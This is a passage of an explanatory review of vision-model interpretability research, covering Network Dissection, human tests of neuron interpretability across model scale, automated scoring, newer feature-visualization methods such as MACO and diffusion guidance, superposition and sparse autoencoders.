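Both neurons have their lowest activation at a pixel value of 0 and their highest at 1, so a viewer would see the same pair of pictures for each. But at a pixel value of 0.5, one neuron is off and the other is fully on. The viewer can't tell from the pictures whether the activation at that point is closer to the top or the bottom of its range, and any single guess at the activation is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the neurons.

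The pictures are only guaranteed to be enough for predicting a neuron's behaviour if the neuron computes a very simple function, such as a constant or a straight-line function of one input. Knowing that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to another can also help.

The theorem is compatible with Borowski's experiment, in which people were right 82% of the time, because it concerns the worst case. It covers every possible image, including static that no camera would produce, and every function the viewer can't rule out. It doesn't establish how often training produces neurons as awkward as the ones in the table. People's guesses may suit the neurons that training usually produces, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open how to tell in advance when they do.

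Geirhos and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to a neuron's top five or ten dataset examples, since two functions can agree on those images and differ almost everywhere else. They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network and form hypotheses, and other methods to confirm the hypotheses.

The theorem also suggests that simpler neurons should be easier to understand from their pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 neurons, using human scores from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which tested people on nine networks. For each neuron, they started the optimization from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Neurons whose gradient turned less in the first few steps tended to get better scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36.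 How far the whole path strayed from a straight line had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest training networks to have more linear neurons to see whether people understand them better.

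## Do neurons become easier to understand as models grow?

The experiments on people described so far used only InceptionV1, so they can't show whether other networks are easier or harder to understand. Testing the prediction that better vision models have crisper concepts requires applying the same measure to several networks, which researchers have done in two main ways. One is to count the concepts that a network's neurons detect, and ResNet scores higher on this than InceptionV1, which scores higher than AlexNet. The other is to measure how well people can predict a neuron's response, and this hasn't improved with scale.

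### Matching neurons with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a collection of labelled pictures called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes, and most of its labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. The method compares a neuron with a concept in four steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
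2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its picture, and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels labelled as the concept.

The score is called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

The score is the overlap divided by the union, each totaled over the whole collection of pictures. Suppose a lamp covers 100 pixels of one picture and the neuron marks 80 pixels, 60 of them on the lamp. In a second picture, which has no lamp, the neuron marks 40 pixels. The total overlap is 60 pixels and the total union is 120 + 40 = 160 pixels, so the score is 60/160, or 0.375.

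Few neurons do this well. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the same work, singles out bus and aeroplane detectors for scoring above 0.25. A neuron counts as a detector if it scores above 0.04. This is lenient, because marked and labelled regions of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels. According to Bau and colleagues, a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

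A neuron that qualifies as a detector for several concepts is labeled with only the highest-scoring one. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its neurons detect, so ten lamp detectors count as one.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the automatic labels described the image patches that most activated each neuron. They tested only neurons that people had found interpretable, in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

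The gap in the first layer comes partly from Broden's vocabulary, which has few labels for simple patterns and none for a curve at a particular angle. InceptionV1's curve detectors would probably score badly for this reason, even though they are among the most carefully studied neurons in any network.

### More concepts or clearer neurons?

Bau and colleagues ranked four networks by the number of concepts detected in each network's last convolutional layer, and Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet to the ranking. The parameter counts are rounded from commonly quoted values.

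| Rank | Network | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet-152 | 152 | about 60 million |
| 2 | DenseNet-161 | 161 | about 29 million |
| 3 | VGG-16 | 16 | about 140 million |
| 4 | InceptionV1 | 22 | about 7 million |
| 5 | AlexNet | 8 | about 60 million |

The more accurate networks are generally ahead, as predicted. Bau and colleagues suggested that depth helps, but VGG-16 beat InceptionV1 with fewer layers. Parameter count doesn't explain the order either, since InceptionV1 has the fewest parameters and still beat AlexNet.

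Width probably explains some of the differences. When Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with an average and widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons, it detected many more concepts, although its accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few more.

ResNet-152 has 2,048 neurons in its last layer, four times as many as VGG-16. That layer covers more nameable concepts in total, but when Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of neurons, VGG had the highest ratio. ResNet's lead in total concepts therefore doesn't show that its typical neuron is clearer.

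Training also affected what networks detected. Networks trained on scenes detected more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. AlexNets trained without labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained a small ResNet to write captions, and it developed many object detectors. This was some evidence, four years before CLIP, that a network can learn about objects from captions.

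Experiments on AlexNet showed that a network's neurons can become harder to interpret with almost no loss of accuracy. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts. After Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers to use the mixtures, the network's accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained those layers without the rotation.

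A network can therefore classify well without a separate neuron for each concept, so better classification doesn't guarantee clearer neurons. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training and became standard in later networks, is a possible example. It raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of concepts detected.

### Nine models tested on people

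For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave people Borowski's task, choosing which of two photographs strongly activates a neuron, on nine models. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They chose the models to compare several kinds of change:

| What changes | Models |
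|---|---|
| Width and depth | InceptionV1, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Basic design | ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-B |
| Training data: about 1 million labelled images or 400 million captioned ones | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, each with a CLIP version |
| Resistance to adversarial examples | ResNet-50 and a version trained to resist them |

They drew 84 neurons from each model, for each one picking a layer at random and then a neuron within it. Drawing from all the neurons at once would have favoured the later layers, which are usually wider. About 30 people saw each neuron with each kind of explanatory image.

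More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, but only about 76,000 passed the quality checks. About 10,600 of the rejected responses failed only because the person had taken part before. Other checks included questions with obvious answers and limits on how quickly or slowly people could answer.

People shown dataset examples were right about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and neither ConvNeXt-B nor the vision transformers did better than InceptionV1. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no clear relation to these scores. Models whose decisions were more like people's did no better either.

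Feature visualizations helped people less than photographs did for every model, and the visualizations' scores seemed to fall as model accuracy rose. The exception was the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its visualizations helped significantly more than those of any other model except InceptionV1, though still much less than photographs. Such a network responds less to the tiny patterns that usually spoil optimized images, so this result fits the explanations for why optimization produces noise.

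The 80% score is less impressive than it sounds because the photographs again came from the extremes of each neuron's range. The researchers repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with the same explanatory images but less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation.

Just moving to the 99th percentile lowered scores sharply when people saw dataset examples and brought them close to chance when they saw feature visualizations. A high score for a neuron on the easy test also poorly predicted how far its score would fall. People had learned to recognize what activates a neuron most strongly without learning how it usually behaves.

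The researchers considered whether the harder photographs might activate the neuron for a different reason than the explanatory images do, which would make the test unfair. They found that activations tail off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, and took this as a sign that the neuron responds to the same thing at lower activations. But activations can tail off smoothly even when what the neuron responds to changes, as it does in CLIP's East Africa neuron. If such changes are common, the low scores may reflect the choice of explanatory images more than the neurons themselves.

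### What the nine models leave open

The test did not include AlexNet, so it can't show whether InceptionV1 is clearer than AlexNet, the only comparison that supported the original prediction. It also left out RN50x4, the CLIP model that researchers know best. The largest model tested has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, a narrow range now that vision models have billions.

The way the researchers chose neurons may have favoured InceptionV1. They took its neurons only from the outputs of the Inception modules, as earlier studies had done. In the other convolutional networks, they also included normalization layers, whose neurons tend to be less interpretable, according to later work.

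InceptionV1 may also have had an advantage in the tests with feature visualizations, because the method's designers had tuned its settings on that network. For each model, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term, which they considered the most important settings, but kept most of the others. They also did not use a published method for vision transformers, because one of its steps seemed hard to justify. None of this affects the scores with dataset examples, which are better evidence about the models themselves.

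A single average can also hide differences between layers. In both CLIP models, neurons in later layers scored higher than those in earlier ones, but this trend was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel suggest that training on a very large dataset may make later layers clearer and early layers less clear.

This may explain why CLIP's researchers judged 76% of their sample interpretable, since they drew it entirely from the last convolutional layer. The two results are compatible, but neither directly confirms the other, because the studies used different CLIP models and very different standards for calling a neuron interpretable.

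Finally, the test scored only single neurons, so it could miss clear concepts that a model stores in superposition.

### Replacing people with a similarity score

Tests like this are too expensive to run on whole networks. The researchers estimate that scoring all of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. This assumes about 7,000 neurons, though the total depends on which channels inside the Inception modules one counts. At roughly $3.50 per neuron, scoring a network with 600,000 neurons would cost about $2 million.

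Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program. It compares each of the two test photographs with the neuron's explanatory images, using DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look that was tuned to match human judgments. The probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

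q⁺ is the photograph that activates the neuron strongly, q⁻ is the one that activates it weakly, E⁺ and E⁻ are the two sets of explanatory images, and s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The function σ turns a number into a probability, and α sets how confident the program is.

Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating set and 0.3 to the other. The weakly activating photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The bracket is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. With an α of 5, chosen for illustration, the probability is σ(2), or 88%. A neuron's score is the average probability over 20 such pairs.

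The program's scores correlated closely with the human ones, at 0.98 for whole-model averages and 0.80 for single neurons. Even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 for single neurons, because the human scores are noisy, with only about 30 answers per neuron.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested predictions made in advance. From the neurons in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that nobody had yet tested on people, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The program predicted about 99% correct answers for the highest-scoring neurons in both networks, and 63% and 59% for the lowest-scoring. In a new experiment with 236 participants, the results were close to these predictions.

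Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models, which would have cost about $250 million with human participants at $3.50 per neuron. More accurate models tended to have lower interpretability scores, and scores also tended to fall as a model became more accurate during training. The project page also shows that convolutional and linear layers mostly score higher than normalization layers.

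The models differ in many aspects of their design and data, so comparing them can't show what causes the decline. The result from training is more informative because the design and number of parameters stay fixed while accuracy changes.

The program does the same task as the human participants, so its scores have the same limits. The task uses only photographs that produce extreme activations, and a neuron that responds to a small detail in very different scenes could score badly because the scenes look different as a whole. All 835 models had also received at least some training on ImageNet, so the results provide little evidence about models trained only on captions.

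*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents other automatic measures, including one for how clear a concept is and one for whether its examples have several distinct meanings. Its user study compared these measures with human perception.

### Getting the answer by elimination

People can do well on Borowski's task without knowing what activates a neuron, because the images that activate it least may help them rule out the wrong photograph. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating explanatory images with images from the middle of the neuron's activation range, which should reveal almost nothing about what it detects. If people relied only on what activates the neuron, they would now score 50%.

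| Model | Score in the 2023 test | Score with uninformative images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | about 27 points |

ResNet-50 is ahead on raw scores but behind after the correction. The reversal is uncertain, because each corrected score has a margin of error of about two points and the gap is only about four. But the experiment shows that a three-point lead on this task means little. This weakens any claim that the newer models are slightly worse more than it weakens the finding that none is much better.

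Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features, which avoids judging a model by neurons that mix several concepts. They showed participants an optimized image and nine photographs with heatmaps of where a feature was active. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described it in words, so they could not answer by ruling out a wrong photograph.

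The click score is 50 when someone clicks on a place with average activation, and higher when they do better. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

| Model | Trained with | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
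| ViT-B/16 | labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four models are about the same size as ViT-B/16, so the table mostly compares training methods. All four scored lower than ViT-B/16 on both measures, even though they classify ImageNet photographs more accurately. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores, so a researcher who relied on their own sense of understanding would have ranked it as the easiest to understand.

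ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, the two models trained with labels, are the only pair that differs mainly in size. ViT-B/16 has about four times as many parameters and did better on both measures in the table. The two were almost equal on a third measure, how well people's descriptions fit the images. This comparison is weak evidence against the claim that larger models are harder to understand, since it covers only one pair.

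Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which could be chance or a real decline in interpretability as accuracy rises. The test may also favour models trained with labels, because the researchers trained the autoencoders on ImageNet photographs and chose features that mattered for ImageNet categories. CLIP may have clear features for things that ImageNet doesn't cover.

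The best predictor they found was how concentrated a feature's activation is. People can more easily see what a feature responds to when it is active on a small part of the picture than when it is active all over. Concentration correlated at 0.91 with the click scores and 0.99 with how well the descriptions fit. The 2023 study had looked for a similar relation among single neurons and found none, so the relation may hold between models or for extracted features but not for single neurons.

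### Some neurons become clearer and others less clear

An average can also stay flat because two groups of neurons change in opposite directions. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, a much wider range than in the 2023 test.

Researchers separated neurons that have a close match in an independently trained model from those that don't. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was.

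A neuron counted as clear if GPT-5.4 found a single visual feature shared by the 20 images that activated it most. In a sample of neurons from CLIP-style models of several sizes, matched neurons were clear more often as the models grew, and unmatched neurons were clear less often.

Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for space. In their mathematical model, a network has a limited budget for keeping features separate, and the budget grows in proportion to the number of neurons N. A feature's importance falls with its rank r as r^(−β), where β is above 1. The network uses its budget best by giving the most important features their own neurons and leaving the rest mixed together. The number of well-separated features then grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N. For example, if β is 5/3, the number grows as N^0.6.

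Invented numbers show what this could do to an average:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 40,000 | 600,000 |
| Matched neurons | 4,000, of which 60% are clear | 20,000, of which 80% are clear |
| Other neurons | 36,000, of which 30% are clear | 580,000, of which 25% are clear |
| Clear neurons in total | 13,200 | 161,000 |
| Share of all neurons | 33% | 27% |

The larger model has about twelve times as many clear neurons, but a neuron picked at random is less likely to be clear.

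The evidence for this pattern in real vision models depends on a language model's judgment of the images that activate each neuron most strongly, so it doesn't show whether the matched neurons are also clear at ordinary activations. Dravid and colleagues describe their measures of clarity as proxies suited to comparing groups.

### Why counts and averages disagree

*Network Dissection* puts ResNet-152 well ahead of InceptionV1, while the 2023 test finds no advantage for ResNet-50. Most of this difference comes from what they measure: *Network Dissection* counts the concepts a layer detects, and the 2023 test measures how clear individual neurons are. A wide layer can detect more concepts even if its typical neuron is no clearer. When concepts are counted per neuron, VGG leads.

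The two studies also cover different layers. *Network Dissection* ranked networks by their last convolutional layer, where neurons that detect objects are most common. The 2023 test drew from layers throughout each network, so a model whose neurons are clear in late layers but unclear in early ones would do better on *Network Dissection*'s measure than on the 2023 test.

The standards for calling a neuron understandable also differ. A neuron whose responses overlap slightly with the label "dog" can count as a dog detector even if it also responds to cars. A curve detector may match no label, even though people could easily predict its response from a few examples.

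The results from training are harder to fit to Olah's graph than the differences between models. A network starts training far below human level, yet its neurons tended to become less clear as its accuracy improved. The differences between models could fit if neurons became clearer from AlexNet to ResNet as models approached human level, then less clear in later models that passed it.

Training on more data doesn't seem to make neurons easier to understand either. In the 2023 test, CLIP showed no overall gain despite training on 400 million captioned images. One might have expected a gain if overfitting had made neurons in earlier models unclear. Overfitting could still be part of the reason, since CLIP's later layers did improve.

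Superposition fits the evidence best. It could explain an advantage for InceptionV1 over AlexNet, which has fewer neurons. But a larger model can also use its extra neurons to represent more features, in which case the typical neuron would still respond to as many features as before.

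## What had to change to visualize features in newer and larger models?

The 2017 method for visualizing InceptionV1 no longer produced readable images when applied to newer vision models. Single neurons were also often the wrong thing to visualize. If a network stores its features in superposition, even a perfect image of one neuron shows only part of a feature or a mixture of several. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers changed both how they made images and what they chose to visualize.

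The recipe failed on networks that were deeper or had a newer design, but the number of parameters was not the cause. The recipe works on VGG-16, which has about 140 million parameters. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that it fails on ResNet50V2, a revised ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet has.

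### Why the noise came back

The 2017 recipe slows the growth of an image's fine waves but doesn't prevent it. Fel and colleagues suspect that in very deep networks these waves eventually grow strong anyway. They used the recipe to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories in a vision transformer, then averaged the strength of each frequency across the images. The fine waves were much stronger than in ImageNet photographs, a difference the researchers had not seen in older networks such as VGG.

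The usual remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image more during the search, and deeper networks generally need more of this. VGG needed about a dozen transformations, but Fel and colleagues write that no number of them is enough for newer designs. Their measurement shows what is wrong with the images but can't establish that depth is the cause, because a vision transformer differs from VGG in almost every other respect too.

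### Choosing different neurons in a transformer

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, got readable images from transformers largely by looking in a different place. ViT-B/16 keeps a list of 768 numbers for each patch of the image, and each of its 12 blocks updates these lists in two steps:

1. In the attention step, the block computes a query, a key and a value from each patch's list. It compares a patch's query with every patch's key to decide how much of each value to copy.
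2. In the feed-forward step, the block expands each list to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth relative of the ReLU called GELU to each number, and compresses the result back to 768.

Images optimized for queries, keys and values were mostly high-frequency noise, but those optimized for the 3,072 numbers after the GELU were readable. Ghiasi and colleagues think 768 numbers are too few to keep all the features apart, while the wider layer has enough room. Consistent with this, their failed images from early layers, which have fewer features to store, still made some sense. Zhu and Cangelosi also found recognizable textures and patterns when they visualized the 768-number lists in the first five layers.

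The GELU may be another reason. It acts on each number separately, which favors aligning features with single numbers during training. Queries and keys don't pass through such a function. The wide layer differs from the others in both respects, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

To generate the images, Ghiasi and colleagues combined a total variation penalty with random shifts, colour changes and noise that fades out over 400 steps. The shifts were up to 32 pixels, or two patches in ViT-B/16, so large shifts don't by themselves prevent readable images. The researchers tried the method on 38 models. For one feature in a CLIP transformer, the generated image showed skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated the feature most contained skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons. Such pairs of images and photographs are the main evidence that the method works. The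 researchers did not test whether the images help people predict anything.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose not to use this method because of one questionable step. The field had no generally accepted alternative for transformers. But they followed Ghiasi and colleagues' advice about where to look, and tested only feed-forward neurons in their transformers.

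### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues changed the way of making the image. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Their method, MACO, gives every wave the average magnitude it has in ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases. The image is

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases and F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. The search has half as many numbers to adjust as before, and it can't make fine waves stronger than they are in an average photograph.

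Phases alone leave a lot of freedom, because they determine where waves reinforce one another. Take a wave of strength 1 and a finer one, with three times the frequency, of strength 1/3. The table gives their sum over the first quarter of the coarse wave's cycle:

| Point in the coarse wave's cycle | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both waves start together | 0 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
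| Fine wave shifted by half its cycle | 0 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 1.33 |

The first sum rises steeply and then stays fairly flat, like the edge of an object. The second rises to a narrow peak. Experiments on human vision show that people recognize objects mainly from phase, so Fel and colleagues let the optimization change the phase.

MACO needs only two random alterations, cropping the image to about a quarter of its size on average and adding a little noise. It runs for 256 steps. It records which parts of the image the gradient changed most and makes the rest transparent.

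For each of three networks, Fel and colleagues made 500 images, each maximizing the network's score for one ImageNet category. They tested the images by showing them to six other classifiers. The table gives the average share of images that these classifiers labelled correctly. FlexiViT is a transformer that can work with image patches of different sizes.

| Network visualized | 2017 recipe | MACO |
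|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 40% | 81% |
| ViT | 40% | 64% |
| ResNet50V2 | 38% | 91% |

Other classifiers have no access to the network that produced the images, so this is good evidence that the images contain something recognizable. It is weaker evidence that they accurately show what the network responds to, because all the classifiers learned from photographs and may do better on any image with the spatial frequencies of a photograph.

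Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people to choose between two copies of a photograph with different parts covered. Those who saw MACO images chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw images from the 2017 recipe. The older images did not help significantly more than no images. The vision transformer was harder to understand than VGG-16 or ResNet-50, whatever images people saw. The test covered only output categories, and nobody saw dataset examples, so it can't show whether MACO closes the gap with ordinary photographs.

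The 2017 recipe can in principle produce any image, but MACO can't because it fixes the magnitudes. For example, a regular grid of fine stripes puts nearly all its strength into a few waves, and no choice of phases will produce that from the average magnitudes of photographs. For a neuron that detects such a grid, MACO would produce a compromise. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may sometimes need to depart from natural frequencies. In their tests on FlexiViT, removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the activation but made the images less like photographs.

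### Matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* looks for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of maximizing a neuron's activation. The reference images are random photographs of the category for an output category, and the patches of photographs that activate the neuron most for a neuron inside the network.

The method compares activations by rank. Suppose a channel has these activations at four positions:

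| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image | 2 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Reference photograph | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Target for the new image | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The photograph's highest value, 6, becomes the target at position 4, where the new image has its highest value. The next highest, 1, becomes the target at position 2, and the other two positions get zeros. The search then reduces the average squared difference, 18.5 here, between the new image's values and their targets. This keeps one strong response and weakens the rest. Ordinary maximization would raise all four values, which is how an image fills up with copies of the same eye.

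Photographs also contain things that have nothing to do with the neuron. An ear detector's top patches may all show grass, which activates other channels. *VITAL* therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the neuron's activation. If the grass channels contributed nothing, their targets become zero and the search is not pushed to draw grass.

The method runs on large versions of the vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, trained on ImageNet. Generating an image for an output category takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO, and generating one for an inner neuron takes two to three minutes. At the inner-neuron rate, one computer could visualize all 5,744 channels of InceptionV1 in about ten days, so computing time is not a serious obstacle.

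Faithfulness is a bigger concern. The original argument for optimization was that it does not depend on which things appear together in photographs. *VITAL* reintroduces that dependence and relies on the estimated contributions to remove it. If those estimates are wrong, the image will show the grass and still look convincing. Because the references for "husky" are photographs of huskies, a recognizable husky in the visualization is weak evidence about how the network distinguishes huskies from wolves.

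### Letting a diffusion model draw

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step until a realistic picture remains. It is much stronger than the generators Nguyen and his co-authors used in 2016.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to visualize features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from a convolutional version of DINOv3. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, predicts what the finished picture will look like and computes the feature's activation on it. It then nudges the unfinished picture in the direction that raises this activation. The aim is to draw pictures with probability

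q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is how likely the generator is to produce picture x unaided, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets the strength of the nudge. Suppose 90% of the generator's pictures show plain sky, with an activation of 0, and 10% show wings, with an activation of 3. With β at 1, wings make up 69% of the pictures, and with β at 2 they make up 98%. The result is a sample of typical pictures that activate the feature, while ordinary optimization looks for a single extreme one.

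Four people and two language models rated sets of four pictures for 100 features, without knowing which method had produced them. They scored each set from 1 to 4 for how clearly it conveyed a shared meaning. All methods had to reach about the same activation. DiffExplainer, the third method in the comparison, searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate pictures that strongly activate the feature.

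| Method | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

These ratings measure how readable the pictures are. A rater who sees four clear pictures of wings will give a high score even if the feature doesn't respond to wings in new photographs, and nobody tested whether it does.

Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments shows how much of such a picture can come from something other than the feature. They guided the generator with both a feature and CLIP's score for how well the picture matches a fixed piece of text. Across four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the text score rose from 4 to 41, and the contents changed completely. Because all four activate the feature about equally, we can't use its activation to decide which one is the right explanation.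 They used the experiment to criticize methods guided by text, but the generator's own biases can influence a picture in the same way. Zhou and colleagues concede that their method may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that are important to the network.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) works without gradients. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the program records how strongly they activate the neuron. The language model then uses the scores to propose another concept, and the process runs for ten rounds. One neuron's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting" and finally to "physical exercise".

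The labels did well on newly generated pictures. For DINOv3, the method scored 0.94 and the best earlier methods scored 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 means that pictures of the labelled concept activate the neuron no more than other pictures do. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how closely a neuron's activation follows each image's similarity to the label. That correlation was only about 0.03 for DINOv3 and 0.08 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, though both were higher than for the other methods tested. An automatic measure of similarity is noisy, which lowers the correlation, but a neuron can evidently respond to clear pictures of a concept even when the concept explains very little of its overall behaviour.

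### Three features in two neurons

Better images don't help much if the neuron has no single meaning. The superposition hypothesis explains why this should be common. Suppose a layer has two neurons but the network needs three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction, with equal angles of 120 degrees between them:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations here can be negative, as they can in the vector a transformer keeps for each patch. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with the feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

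| Features in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, its reading is exact. When two are present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together, and most things that appear in photographs appear in only a small share of them.

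Optimizing an image for each neuron would produce feature A for neuron 1 and feature B for neuron 2. Feature C would appear in neither image, although the network represents it just as well.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from that list. One common version computes

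z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

and trains the weights W_enc and W_dec and the constants b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the activation vector, x̂ is the rebuilt version and z is the list of features. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Other versions instead add a penalty to the loss, λ · Σ|z_i|, which grows with the total of the feature activations. Either way, the network has to explain each image with a few features.

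In the example with two neurons, suppose the encoder and decoder have learned the three directions, b is zero and k is 1. For the activations (0.9, 0.1), the encoder gives 0.9 for A and negative numbers for B and C. TopK keeps the 0.9, the decoder returns (0.9, 0), and the loss is 0.1², or 0.01. Training doesn't specify A, B or C, so if the encoder and decoder learn these directions, it is because they allow the shortest accurate descriptions of the activations.

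Gorton applied the method to the early layers of InceptionV1 in 2024 and found curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron study had missed. Some of them fill gaps between the orientations that the ten known neurons detect. Olah's team knew the curve family better than any other part of the network, so finding new detectors there is good evidence that a list of neurons is not a complete list of features.

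*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* directly compares features with neurons in transformers. The researchers trained autoencoders on every layer of an ordinary ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Raters then judged whether 640 examples per layer of the ordinary ViT, drawn at random from features and neurons, were interpretable, without knowing which were which. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the features clearly higher in every layer.

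What the raters saw also mattered. Features in early layers looked meaningless beside whole photographs but made sense beside the exact patch that activated them. One feature responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner fits inside a single patch. Features in the middle layers remained hard to interpret, because some represent things like the gap between two objects.

The same work measured how well a small circuit can stand in for the whole network. It chose the most important features in each layer, replaced everything else with typical values, and recorded how much of the score for the right category remained. These are averages over circuits of different sizes:

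| Model | Circuits of neurons | Circuits of features |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

For CLIP, the chosen neurons did only slightly better than random ones, which kept 25.0%. Part of the features' high score comes from a correction to the gradients used to choose them, but the gap was still large without it, with CLIP's features keeping 52.2% and its neurons 30.2%. These results are stronger evidence than the ratings because they depend on what the network does rather than on how clear an example looks.

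### Combining features with better images

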